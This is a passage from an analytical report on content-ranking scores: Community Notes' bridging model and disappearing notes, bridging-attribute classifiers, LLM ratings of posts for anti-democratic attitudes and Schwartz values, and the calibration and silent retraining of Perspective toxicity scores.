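X displays few of the notes that contributors write. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to mid-2024. Only 43,782 notes, or 10.0%, ever appeared publicly. In Poynter's sample the share was below 5%, and only 29% of fact-checkable posts carried a note rated helpful. Chuai and colleagues cite several studies in which the share of displayed notes is falling.

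The hidden notes include some that raters judged unhelpful and others that never left the initial status, "Needs More Ratings". A note can remain in that status because too few people rated it or because its raters disagreed. A platform that treated every hidden note as bad would therefore confuse poor quality with controversy and lack of attention.

If note 2 in the example above were an accurate correction, X would still not show it, because one side dislikes it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes up to March 2025 and their 135 million ratings, and compared them with data on political ideology in 13 countries. They found that the model detects the main political divide. As their title indicates, they attribute the weak coverage of polarizing posts to the requirement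 for agreement across that divide. A designer who wants more notes on such posts can lower the threshold, but would then publish more notes that only one side accepts.

Collecting enough ratings also takes time. Peng and Grimmelmann cite evidence that Community Notes does less to stop misinformation early on, when it spreads fastest, and suggest that the algorithm may require too many votes.

### Almost a third of displayed notes disappear

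X keeps recalculating the scores as ratings come in, so it can stop displaying a note it has already published. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes (13,202 of 43,782) later disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely than others to disappear, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely. Notes also disappeared more often from posts by accounts with many followers, and more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones.

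To find out why, the researchers compared ratings from the four hours before a note first appeared with those from the four hours after. They also sorted raters by how closely their past ratings resembled those of the note's writer, using a larger version of the model that represents each rater with 200 numbers instead of one. Similar raters supplied 26.5% of the ratings in those eight hours, and dissimilar raters supplied 7.9%.

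Notes received a burst of ratings after they were displayed, and most of the new ratings were favourable. The number of ratings rose by 90% for notes that eventually disappeared and by 17% for notes that stayed. The notes that disappeared also gained more in overall net approval (helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones). Among dissimilar raters, however, net approval fell after display, and it fell much further for the notes that disappeared. The intercept depends on those raters even when they are a small minority.

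When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ratings that dissimilar raters had given after display, the notes that had disappeared scored substantially higher. They conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarized or strategic rating, and less because of poor quality. But the score is meant to reflect disagreement from the other side, so removing that disagreement will often raise it. The rerun is good evidence of where the losses came from, but it can't establish whether the dissimilar raters were wrong.

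Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't separate sincere disagreement from organised voting, though Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that one note lost its status after a Telegram channel urged subscribers to vote it down. Chance could also play a part. A note appears as soon as its score crosses the threshold, and some notes will cross it because their early ratings happened to be unusually good. Their scores would then fall as more ratings came in, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

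### Scoring a text that nobody has rated

A feed has to rank a post as soon as someone publishes it, before anyone has rated it. Software can estimate missing votes, as in the peacebuilding project, but only after some people have voted. For new posts, designers need a substitute that works from the text alone.

Jigsaw also built classifiers for what it calls bridging attributes. Research on dialogue associates these qualities of a comment with constructive conversation or, if they are negative, with destructive conflict. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how people labelled 11,973 news comments for six of the attributes.

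| Attribute | What a comment with it does | Idea in earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation | Combining several perspectives in one's thinking |
| Curiosity | Tries to clarify, or asks questions to understand a person or topic better | Asking questions to understand another point of view |
| Respect | Shows courtesy or regard for beliefs that differ from the author's | Politeness and mutual respect across divides |
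| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings | Supportive language |
| Alienation | Portrays opponents as less human, inferior or outside society's norms | Such descriptions can persuade audiences to deny people moral consideration |
| Moral outrage | Directs anger or disgust at people who violate ethical standards | Approval from others encourages people to express more outrage |

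A comment assuring someone that things "really will work out okay" is an example of compassion, and "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity" is an example of moral outrage.

The team chose the six qualities from a list of more than 20 after two pilot studies, each with 40 crowdworkers who rated over 200 posts. Agreement in the first pilot was close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.09 to 0.25. After the team rewrote the definitions, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second pilot. The highest value was still slightly below the 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues reported for personal attacks. Untrained raters seem to find it at least as hard to agree on qualities such as curiosity as on abuse.

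For the main dataset, the researchers therefore recruited a small team of American raters through a staffing agency instead of using anonymous crowdworkers. They interviewed each candidate for half an hour and asked them to explain their choices aloud. The raters worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks, in two groups. Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, in which members rated comments separately and then discussed their disagreements. The researchers revised the definitions in response and stopped changing them when training ended. Weekly meetings continued throughout the project.

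Raters were also instructed to adopt the commenter's point of view, including the commenter's feelings and intentions. Perspective's raters, by contrast, had judged whether a comment might drive someone else away.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues report that this method produced better agreement than conventional crowdwork. The discussions probably cleared up many misunderstandings, but people who meet every week can also learn each other's habits, so the higher agreement may partly reflect a shared interpretation that other readers wouldn't recognise. A proprietary model had selected the comments so that more would contain the six attributes, which means they weren't a random sample.

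Jigsaw used human ratings of this kind to fine-tune a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) then used the classifiers in two of the five alternative feeds they tested on Facebook, Reddit and X. One feed ranked posts by a weighted average of the positive attributes. The other also subtracted a weighted average of negative ones, including insult, identity attack, alienation and moral outrage.

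The researchers dropped another classifier, for nuance, because its training data were poor and it had mostly learned to detect long comments. They also averaged the scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation into one because the three were strongly correlated. The correlation could mean that these qualities usually occur together or that the classifiers can't tell them apart.

None of these classifiers measures whether people on the other side of a dispute approve of a post. If someone expanded Post A into a courteous essay with several well-organised arguments for ignoring the other party's judges, it might score well for reasoning and respect, but the other party's supporters would still reject it. "Phone scammers who rob pensioners make me sick" would count as moral outrage, but people from both parties would probably approve of it. Bridging attributes describe a way of talking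 that may help people get along across a divide. They don't always match cross-group approval, which is how those people respond.

### Asking a language model to stand in for both parties

For another of their feeds, Stray and colleagues predicted responses directly by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to what degree an average Republican or an average Democrat would find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The model gave the post a score from 1 to 5 for each party, and the lower of the two became its bridging score. A post needed at least 3 from both sides, so one that scored 3 and 3 would pass, but one that scored 5 and 2 would fail. This method again applies the max-min idea, using two imagined readers instead of two groups of voters.

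The feed replaced posts about political and social issues with others that had passed the test. The replacements came from a prepared collection of posts from sources including news outlets without a strong slant, civil society organisations, governors and members of Congress. A separate classifier identified the political and social posts to replace. The researchers measured its accuracy against human labels at 89.3%, with an F1 of 0.73. They did not systematically validate the bridging scorer.

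Researchers could test the scorer by showing the same posts to Republicans and Democrats and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether a score of 4 reflects what Republicans value or a stereotype of them. Even an accurate prediction for the "average" Republican would not show how much Republicans differ from one another. Max-min agreement, when it uses real votes, counts the share of each group that approves, but it is not obvious how a single imagined reader should rate a post that half of Republicans love and half hate.

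The wording of the question matters too. Community Notes contributors judge whether a note is helpful, while GPT-4o-mini had to predict value, interest and engagement together. A celebrity politician's amusing mishap might interest both parties without helping them understand each other.

Another feed in the same experiment used a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for posts that challenge political stereotypes. Its long prompt included a question about whether a post "promotes trust, empathy, or understanding" across the political spectrum, but the researchers do not list the answer among their filters. Here "bridging" refers to a predicted effect on how readers see each other, whereas elsewhere the experiment used the word for a style of writing and for predicted approval from two parties. Jia and colleagues also rated posts by their predicted effect on readers, judging whether a post "would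 promote" an anti-democratic attitude.

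## Turning an attitude survey into rules for rating posts

Perspective's raters and Community Notes contributors judge texts directly, and software turns their judgements into scores. A societal objective function instead starts with a questionnaire that people answered about themselves. To build theirs, Jia and colleagues picked an attitude that social scientists already measured in surveys, wrote rules for rating posts on that attitude, and gave the rules to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which could rate far more posts than people could.

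They expected the last step to work because survey researchers have to define their terms precisely, and a definition that different people can apply consistently may also be clear enough for a language model. Borrowing a scale also meant they didn't have to write their own, and the Voelkel megastudy had recently used this one with a very large sample. They don't claim that anti-democratic attitudes are the only thing that should affect how a feed is ranked, and they expect others to refine their rules.

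### The eight variables

Voelkel and colleagues define antidemocratic attitudes as support for actions that undermine fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties, or that involve political violence. Their main outcomes were partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. They also measured five other attitudes they considered potentially harmful to democracy. The averages below come from participants who received no treatment, and a higher number always means more of the attitude.

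| Variable | Meaning | Example question, paraphrased | Average (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | How warmly do you feel toward them? | 68.1 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles to help one's party | Should your party refuse to accept elections it loses? | 26.5 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side | Would violence by your party be justified if the other party won more races? | 10.8 |
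| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic behaviour to elect one's own candidate | How would you vote if your party's candidate rejected election defeats? | 52.5 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working with the other party | Should representatives of both parties work together? | 20.9 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? | 53.5 |
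| Social distance | Avoidance of personal contact with the other side | How comfortable are you having close friends from the other party? | 30.7 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party | Did the other party's president win lawfully? | 51.6 |

Jia and colleagues appear to have put three example questions in the wrong rows of their list: those about trusting people, having close friends and working together. This report puts each question beside the definition it fits.

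Of the eight variables, only the three about undemocratic practices, partisan violence and undemocratic candidates clearly match Voelkel and colleagues' definition of an antidemocratic attitude. People can distrust strangers, or avoid friends from the other party, without wanting to weaken elections. The variables also relate to ideology differently, as more conservative participants tended to score higher on six but lower on social distance and support for partisan violence. Jia and colleagues call all eight "anti-democratic attitudes" and give them equal weight.

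### From questions to ratings

A survey question about having friends from the other party can't be applied directly to a post. Jia and colleagues decided to rate posts by how far they "would promote" each attitude in readers, so they had to choose features of a text that would indicate this. For social distance, they chose words that increase distrust, hate or prejudice, emotion or exaggeration, and events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting.

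The team developed the rules on real posts. They used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for monitoring public Facebook posts, to collect the 10,000 political posts from January 2023 with the most likes, comments and other interactions. The team's two annotators rated 405 of these, sampled across different levels of engagement. They took most of the rules from the existing research, but added some features they noticed as they worked, including "emotion or exaggeration".

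Every post received a rating from 1 to 3 on each variable, where 1 means that the attitude is absent and 3 that it is strongly present. The total is the sum:

democratic attitude score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈

Possible totals range from 8 to 24, and higher scores are worse, despite the scale's name. Defending democracy doesn't improve a post's score, so a post urging people to respect an election result can score no better than one about road repairs.

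Jia and colleagues turned the rules into eight prompts for GPT-4, one for each variable. Each prompt contained the variable's name and definition, the relevant features, and instructions for choosing a number, but no example posts. GPT-4 returned a rating and a reason. The team used 205 of the posts to improve the prompts and kept the other 200 for testing.

The prompts don't mention the decision to judge a post by its effect on its audience. For partisan animosity, for example, the instruction is to rate "the following message's partisan animosity", which a model could reasonably interpret as asking what the message expresses. Only the features connect a post to its likely effect.

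### The gap in the rules

The prompt for undemocratic practices names three features: support for undemocratic practices, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration. GPT-4 should choose a rating as follows:

- **1** if the post has none of the features
- **2** if it has name-calling or emotion but does not support undemocratic practices
- **3** if it has all three

Post B, about "lying clowns" who should accept the vote count, gets a 2 for its tone although it supports a democratic practice. Post A politely recommends ignoring judges appointed by the other party. The prompt's definition of undemocratic practices includes attacks on judicial independence, so Post A clearly has the first feature. But it has neither of the others, and none of the rules covers that combination. The same rules appear in the body of the paper and in its appendix, so the gap is probably not a misprint in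 one of them.

GPT-4 still had to return a number for posts like A, and the instructions don't determine which one. It also ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that allows some randomness, so it could have returned a different number on another run.

The next table shows how all eight sets of rules rate the two posts. The ratings assume that Post A contains no hostile or emotional language. A dash means that the rules, read literally, assign no rating.

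| Variable | What earns a 2 | What earns a 3 | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Name-calling or emotion | Both | 1 | 3 |
| Undemocratic practices | Name-calling or emotion, without support for the practices | Support, name-calling and emotion | – | 2 |
| Partisan violence | Name-calling or emotion, without support for violence | Support, name-calling and emotion | 1 | 2 |
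| Undemocratic candidates | Support for such candidates, without name-calling or emotion | Support, name-calling and emotion | 1 | – |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Words that reduce trust (including name-calling), or emotion | Both | 1 | 3 |
| Social distrust | Words that reduce trust (including name-calling), or emotion | Both | 1 | 3 |
| Social distance | Words that increase distrust or hate, without emotion or a damaging event | Such words, emotion and a damaging event | 1 | – |
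| Biased evaluation of facts | Partial facts or a stance on a controversial issue, or emotion | Both | 2 | 3 |

Post A totals between 9 and 11, depending on the number used for its missing entry, and Post B totals between 18 and 22. A rater could dispute some of these entries, but hardly enough to reverse the order. A feed that demotes high-scoring posts would push down the angry demand to accept an election result (Post B) and leave the polite call to ignore the courts (Post A) near the top.

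Emotion or exaggeration counts toward all eight variables, and name-calling counts toward most of them. The features for opposition to bipartisanship and for social distrust are identical, so an angry insult raises both scores. A post that calmly argues for a higher minimum wage gets a 2 for biased evaluation of facts just because it takes a political stance. Much of the total therefore measures incivility and one-sidedness, although its name comes from research on democracy.

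Counting tone makes sense for partisan animosity, which the project set out to reduce. Strong emotion might also make an undemocratic proposal more persuasive, which would justify rating a furious version of Post A higher than the polite one. But that possibility doesn't justify giving Post B a 2 for undemocratic practices. A simple fix would be to rate this variable 1 when a post shows no support for undemocratic practices, 2 when it hints at support and 3 when it states it openly. Post A would then get a 3 and Post B a 1.

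### How well GPT-4 matched the annotators

Jia and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with the annotators' on the 200 test posts. The totals agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 and a Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put items in the same order, of 0.75. GPT-4's total differed from the annotators' by an average of 1.2 points. Agreement on the separate variables varied widely.

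| Variable | Alpha between the two annotators | Alpha between GPT-4 and the annotators | Identical ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.89 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Undemocratic practices | 0.80 | −0.09 | 72.5% |
| Partisan violence | 0.70 | 0.73 | 90.0% |
| Undemocratic candidates | 0.80 | 0.32 | 97.5% |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.81 | 0.69 | 89.0% |
| Social distrust | 0.78 | 0.61 | 79.0% |
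| Social distance | 0.81 | 0.69 | 77.5% |
| Biased evaluation of facts | 0.76 | 0.51 | 56.0% |

For undemocratic practices, alpha was slightly below zero, meaning GPT-4 and the annotators agreed a little less than chance would predict. The annotators gave 99% of the test posts a 1 on this variable, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them 99% of the time. GPT-4 matched them on 72.5% of the posts, so it must have given a 2 or a 3 to about a quarter of the posts in which the annotators saw no support for undemocratic practices.

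Jia and colleagues attribute the poor result to having too few positive examples to calibrate the model. But support for undemocratic candidates was just as rare, and GPT-4 matched the annotators' ratings on it 97.5% of the time. The difference could come from the prompts, which give a 2 for name-calling or emotion alone when rating undemocratic practices but not when rating undemocratic candidates. The older GPT-3.5 also matched the annotators less often on practices (81.5%) than on candidates (88.5%).

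Most likely, GPT-4 followed the written rule and the annotators didn't. If they had, 99% of these posts would have to be free of insults, emotion and exaggeration, which is hard to believe of popular political posts on Facebook. The annotators probably gave higher ratings only to posts that actually supported undemocratic practices, as the variable's name suggests. Their good agreement with each other would then reflect a shared understanding that was missing from the prompt.

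With about two positive examples among 200 posts, the test also says almost nothing about whether GPT-4 would recognise a post like A.

### How a good total can hide a failed part

A variable on which nearly every post gets a 1 adds the same amount to nearly every total, so it hardly affects the ranking. Suppose the annotators give a calm post a total of 8 and an angry one a total of 14, both including a 1 for undemocratic practices. GPT-4 gives the same scores, except that it gives the angry post a 2 on that variable. Its totals are 8 and 15, so the order is unchanged. GPT-4 could make this mistake on every angry post and still rank the posts as the annotators did, because anger had already raised the angry posts' scores on the other variables.

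Jia and colleagues also conclude that errors on the two rare variables had little effect on the overall ranking, which is true for these posts. But deleting the rating for undemocratic practices would leave the ranking nearly unchanged, so the high overall agreement is not evidence that the model can detect hostility to democratic rules. In a feed with many posts like A, such errors would have a real effect on the ranking.

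These figures are for an early version of GPT-4, and newer models probably follow instructions more reliably. That would not fix the rules, because a model that applied them perfectly would give Post B a 2 every time and would still have no rating for Post A.

### At least four out of eight

The team next ran a field experiment on X, which required rating posts within seconds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) replaced the three-point ratings with eight yes-or-no questions. They call the set of eight variables AAPA, for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, keeping the two ideas separate as the megastudy did.

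A small language model first picks out the political posts. On 300 posts that people had labelled, its F1 was 0.91. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers chose for its speed, then answers a yes-or-no question for each of the eight variables, such as whether a message expresses "dislike for opposing partisans". If it takes longer than eight seconds to answer, the software records a no. The post's score is the number of yeses, from 0 to 8, and a post counts as AAPA if it scores at least 4.

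The new questions don't mention name-calling or emotion as separate features, and they ask what a post expresses rather than what it would promote. This closes the gap in the earlier rules. Post A should get a yes for undemocratic practices however politely it is worded, and Post B should get a no.

The threshold creates a different problem. Piccardi and colleagues found that support for undemocratic practices, support for violence and support for undemocratic candidates often appear together. Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts also tend to appear together, while opposition to bipartisanship belongs to neither group. A post that shows all four attitudes in the second group qualifies as AAPA even if nothing in it is directed against democracy. A post that shows only the three in the first group scores 3 and does not qualify.

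Such a post is probably uncommon, since people who call for violence against their opponents usually express dislike of them too. Post A is more realistic. It gets a yes for undemocratic practices and might get a second for biased evaluation of facts, because that question still covers posts that take a stance on a controversial issue. It could perhaps get a third for opposition to bipartisanship, but no more than that on a plain reading.

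The questions also overlap. The prompts on undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates both list encouraging political violence as an example, and violence has its own question. A single call to violence could therefore get a yes on all three. Some of the grouping that Piccardi and colleagues observed may come from this wording rather than from how people write.

Before the experiment changed participants' feeds, 30.6% of the political posts in them counted as AAPA. The share was 34.3% for Republicans and 28.5% for Democrats. The most common attitudes were social distance, biased evaluation of facts and partisan animosity. Most AAPA posts therefore probably qualified largely because of hostility and one-sidedness, as high-scoring posts did under the earlier rules.

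Piccardi and colleagues, citing Jia and colleagues, write that their classifier is as accurate as trained annotators are consistent with each other. Jia and colleagues' results don't support so strong a claim. Alpha for the total was 0.895 between the annotators, but 0.78 between them and GPT-4 and 0.76 between them and GPT-3.5. Those tests also used Facebook posts and longer prompts with three-point ratings, whereas the field experiment used posts from X and sent up to ten to the model at once. The field experiment's simpler questions may well work better, but the older figures can't establish that.

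### Rating posts by Schwartz's values

The same method works with scales that have nothing to do with political parties. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes 19 values, including caring, achievement, tradition and tolerance. The theory arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Psychologists use a 57-item questionnaire to measure how much a person cares about each value.

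To apply the theory to posts, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definitions of the values and two posts they had already rated. The model rates how strongly a post expresses each value from 0 to 6, based on the post's text, images and links. It rates all 19 values in one prompt because the theory treats them as related. Piccardi and colleagues had used a separate prompt for each attitude.

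This translation is a smaller step than the one from attitudes to posts, because researchers had already used Schwartz's values to analyse news articles and arguments. The ratings also concern only what a post expresses, so nobody has to guess its effect on readers. For both scales, evidence from the questionnaire may or may not also support the ratings of posts.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 4,562 posts from X that at least four people had rated. They measured how far its ratings were from each post's average human rating. If four people rate a post 0, 2, 2 and 4 for caring, the average is 2, and a model that answers 3 is off by 1. Across all values, GPT-4o was off by 0.95 points on average, while individual raters were off by 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. The model did worse than individual raters on only three values (stimulation, hedonism and achievement),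 and by no more than 0.21 points.

This is better evidence than Jia and colleagues had, because it comes from many more posts and the model came closer to the consensus than a typical individual rater did on nearly every value. But an individual's rating of something as elusive as "stimulation" is an easy standard to beat. An average error can also hide failures on rare values. If a value is absent from nearly every post, a model that always gives a rating of 0 will have a very small error but never identify a post that expresses the value.

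The two projects differ most in how they combine the ratings. Jia and colleagues add up eight variables with equal weights and treat less as better for each. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users give every value a weight w between −1 and 1:

score of a post = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v is the model's rating for a value. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post rated 1 for tradition ranks level with a post rated 4 for personal security, as long as neither expresses any other value the user has weighted. A negative weight moves posts that express that value down the feed.

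The ratings don't distinguish between a post that contradicts a value and one that doesn't express it, because both get a 0. For example, one of the 19 values is compliance with rules and laws, which the interface calls "lawfulness". Post A argues against complying with court rulings, so it should get a 0 for lawfulness, the same as a photograph of a cat. A user who turns lawfulness up to 1 will raise posts that support obeying the law, but can't rank Post A below the photograph. To do that, the user would have to give a negative weight to a value Post A does express, perhaps power, which would also lower other posts about people in charge.

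## What each score tells the people who read it

A moderator who sees 0.8 beside a comment has to know what the number means. The score is also easier to use if people can break it into parts, compare it with older scores and reproduce it. None of the scores described so far does well on all four counts.

### What a toxicity score of 0.8 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* interprets the score in roughly the same way. If the scores were calibrated like this, about 80% of readers would object to comments that score 0.8 and about 30% to comments that score 0.3. But in Kumar and colleagues' survey, only half of the participants agreed that a comment was toxic when Perspective rated it toxic with 90% confidence.

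Hartmann and colleagues point to one reason. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, and real discussions contain far fewer. If 0.8 is an accurate probability on the balanced data, such comments are four times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The probability that a comment is toxic in a real discussion also depends on p, the share of toxic comments there:

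probability = 4p ÷ (4p + 1 − p)

When half of the comments are toxic, this calculation gives 80%. It gives 31% when 10% are toxic, and 3.5% when 0.9% are toxic, which was the share of attacks among randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that toxic comments look the same everywhere, but it shows why the same score should worry the moderator of a hostile forum more than the moderator of a friendly one, and why nobody can infer how common toxicity is from an average score. Rieder and Skop pointed out that the score doesn't measure severity either.

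The same score also means different things in different languages. When Nogara and colleagues translated German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English, the tweets' median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. On average, a moderator using the same threshold for both versions would remove four times as many tweets in German. Translation may soften some insults, but more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries also shared a few values, identical to eight decimal places, which looks like a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues also cite a study in which changing a sentence from active to passive voice could change its score significantly.

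Perspective's separate attributes give readers some idea of what is wrong with a comment, but readers can't work out how much an insult contributed to a main score of 0.8 without knowing how the attributes relate to that score. Google's technical reference describes an option for scoring parts of a comment, which could help locate the offending phrase, but some models may not support it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation doesn't mention. A long post that turned abusive in its second paragraph could therefore get a low score.

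### Why thresholds differ

Someone has to choose the score above which a comment counts as toxic. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, uses 0.7, and *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit, uses 0.75. Both cite Jigsaw's documentation. Nogara and colleagues describe a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that used a threshold of 0.9 for the identity-attack score.

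The choice of threshold can greatly change how much text counts as toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, report Perspective scores for about 99,000 sentences from web pages. At a threshold of 0.5, 25% of the sentences count as toxic, compared with 5% at 0.75.

Different purposes can justify different thresholds. The comment software described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* has a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above it, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite, and if the new version still scores above it, the software sends the comment to a moderator. A false alarm does little harm here, but a researcher who counts toxic comments has no moderator to correct the total. Readers can allow for such differences when a study reports its threshold and the reason for it, but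 Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies report neither.

The podcast study checked its threshold. Two other models agreed with about 93% of the cases that Perspective scored above 0.7, and GPT-4o classified 86% of the flagged passages as toxic. This is decent evidence that most flagged passages were toxic, but it doesn't measure how many toxic passages scored below 0.7. The study also gave each podcast segment the score of its highest-scoring chunk, so longer segments had more chances to score above 0.7.

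Some researchers change the scale. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats Jigsaw's explanation that 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people, then rescales the scores in each dataset so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a dataset's scores run from 0.02 to 0.62, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.80. The new score describes only the comment's position within its own dataset, so 0.80 here doesn't mean 8 out of 10 people.

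The same score can also mean different things on two services, even when both use the same range. Moderation API, which sells a replacement for Perspective, tells customers to reuse their thresholds because both services return scores from 0 to 1. It also offers to validate its scores against a customer's past data, which is a better approach. *Get more for less* (2024) compared Perspective with OpenAI's moderation service on 10,000 texts and found a correlation of only 0.60, so even with a carefully converted threshold, the two services would flag many different texts.

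### The same sentences, scored again

Pozzobon and colleagues scored sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing language models. Each sentence is split in two. Researchers give a model the first part, the prompt, and use Perspective to score what the model writes next. The dataset includes Perspective's scores from before September 2020.

In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% decrease, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale, but only about 5,000 now scored in the top quarter. Since the text was the same, the change came from Jigsaw's model. *Get more for less* also found large discrepancies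 with the published scores in September 2023.

This affects HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models and adds new ones over time. HELM kept each model's original scores, so it compared older models scored by one version of Perspective with newer models scored by another. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 models in April 2023. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking, since a model's rank can change when another model's score does. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place (first is least toxic) because its share of toxic answers fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

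The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking. Lower ranks were fragile because many models were nearly tied. After rescoring, only 1.1 percentage points separated the models in 23rd and 34th place. Even if Jigsaw had never retrained anything, it would have been wrong to read those ranks as clear differences in safety.

Unannounced retraining of Perspective can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, had a worst-case score of 33.2%, based on the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months after publication, they got 23.6%. A team that scored its own method in 2023 and copied UDDIA's older result could mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement over UDDIA.

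Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, and the newer scores may well be more accurate. But users couldn't choose a version or reliably find out when the model had changed. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score, rescoring all the texts in a comparison together, and regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts to detect changes. Once Perspective closes, researchers won't be able to rescore texts and will have to rely on saved scores.

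### A public formula with an unnamed factor

X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can check much more than they could with Perspective. The note intercept can also be roughly interpreted on the rating scale, because adding it to the global intercept gives the rating the model predicts from a rater of average leniency who leans to neither side. For note 1 in the earlier example, that is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, a little above "somewhat helpful".

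But the values depend on how someone fits the model. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted their own version to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. X had published only 2.7% of the notes in one group, even though their average intercept was 0.56, well above X's basic threshold of 0.40. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore compare the notes' intercepts with each other rather than with X's threshold.

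The factor is harder to interpret because it comes without a label, and researchers decide afterwards what it means. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found support for reading it as a left-right political scale, but also found that it partly reflects attitudes toward elites. X uses a single factor to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, and expects to add more factors as the data grow.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor is enough by hiding 2% of the ratings and predicting them. On a scale where "not helpful" is 0 and "helpful" is 1, adding a second factor reduced the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, and adding a third reduced it only to 0.289. When they shuffled the ratings at random, extra factors gave no improvement, as expected if the second factor reflects a real pattern.

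Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether that pattern reflected the topics of the notes rather than the views of the raters. They estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about Covid and Ukraine. The second factor reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for Covid and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first factor did. Raters evidently disagree in a second way that carries over from one topic to another.

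Andreou and Sirivianos call this second division trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. The name is much less certain than the division. They didn't measure anyone's trust, their keywords assigned a topic to only 21% of the notes, and they acknowledge that region or language may explain part of the pattern. The second factor from the Covid and Ukraine test also correlated only weakly (0.26) with the one they had named.

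The second division is closely related to which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes also had lower intercepts in the two-factor model, so adding a factor wouldn't get them published under the current rule, but it would help explain why they weren't. Suppose that, in both parties, people who trust health agencies find a vaccine note excellent and people who distrust them find it useless. With one factor, the note looks mediocre, much like a note that nobody finds very helpful.

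### What outsiders can rerun

An earlier refit by Andreou and Sirivianos, with one factor and fewer notes, came close to X's decisions. In random pairs of one published and one rejected note, the published note had the higher intercept 99.3% of the time. The figure fell to 88% when the comparison also included notes still waiting for more ratings, which make up most unpublished notes.

The formula in the earlier section is only the base of the deployed system. X also runs models for particular topics and groups of users, combines results from several models, filters out some raters and requires a minimum number of net helpful ratings. Another check blocks notes whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction. Note 2 in the earlier example has a factor of 0.55, so it would fail this check even with a much higher intercept. Someone who knows only the formula can explain what X is trying to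 reward, but often not why a particular note is missing.

X doesn't publish the notes' factors, and it keeps only the latest release of the data. Andreou and Sirivianos used the release of 14 June 2026 for their main analysis. They had to run part of their test on the 5 July release, which contained only 55.7 million usable ratings, because the June file was no longer available. Community Notes data are public, but researchers who want others to be able to check a result have to save a copy of the release they used.

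### Eight ratings, one total and a reason

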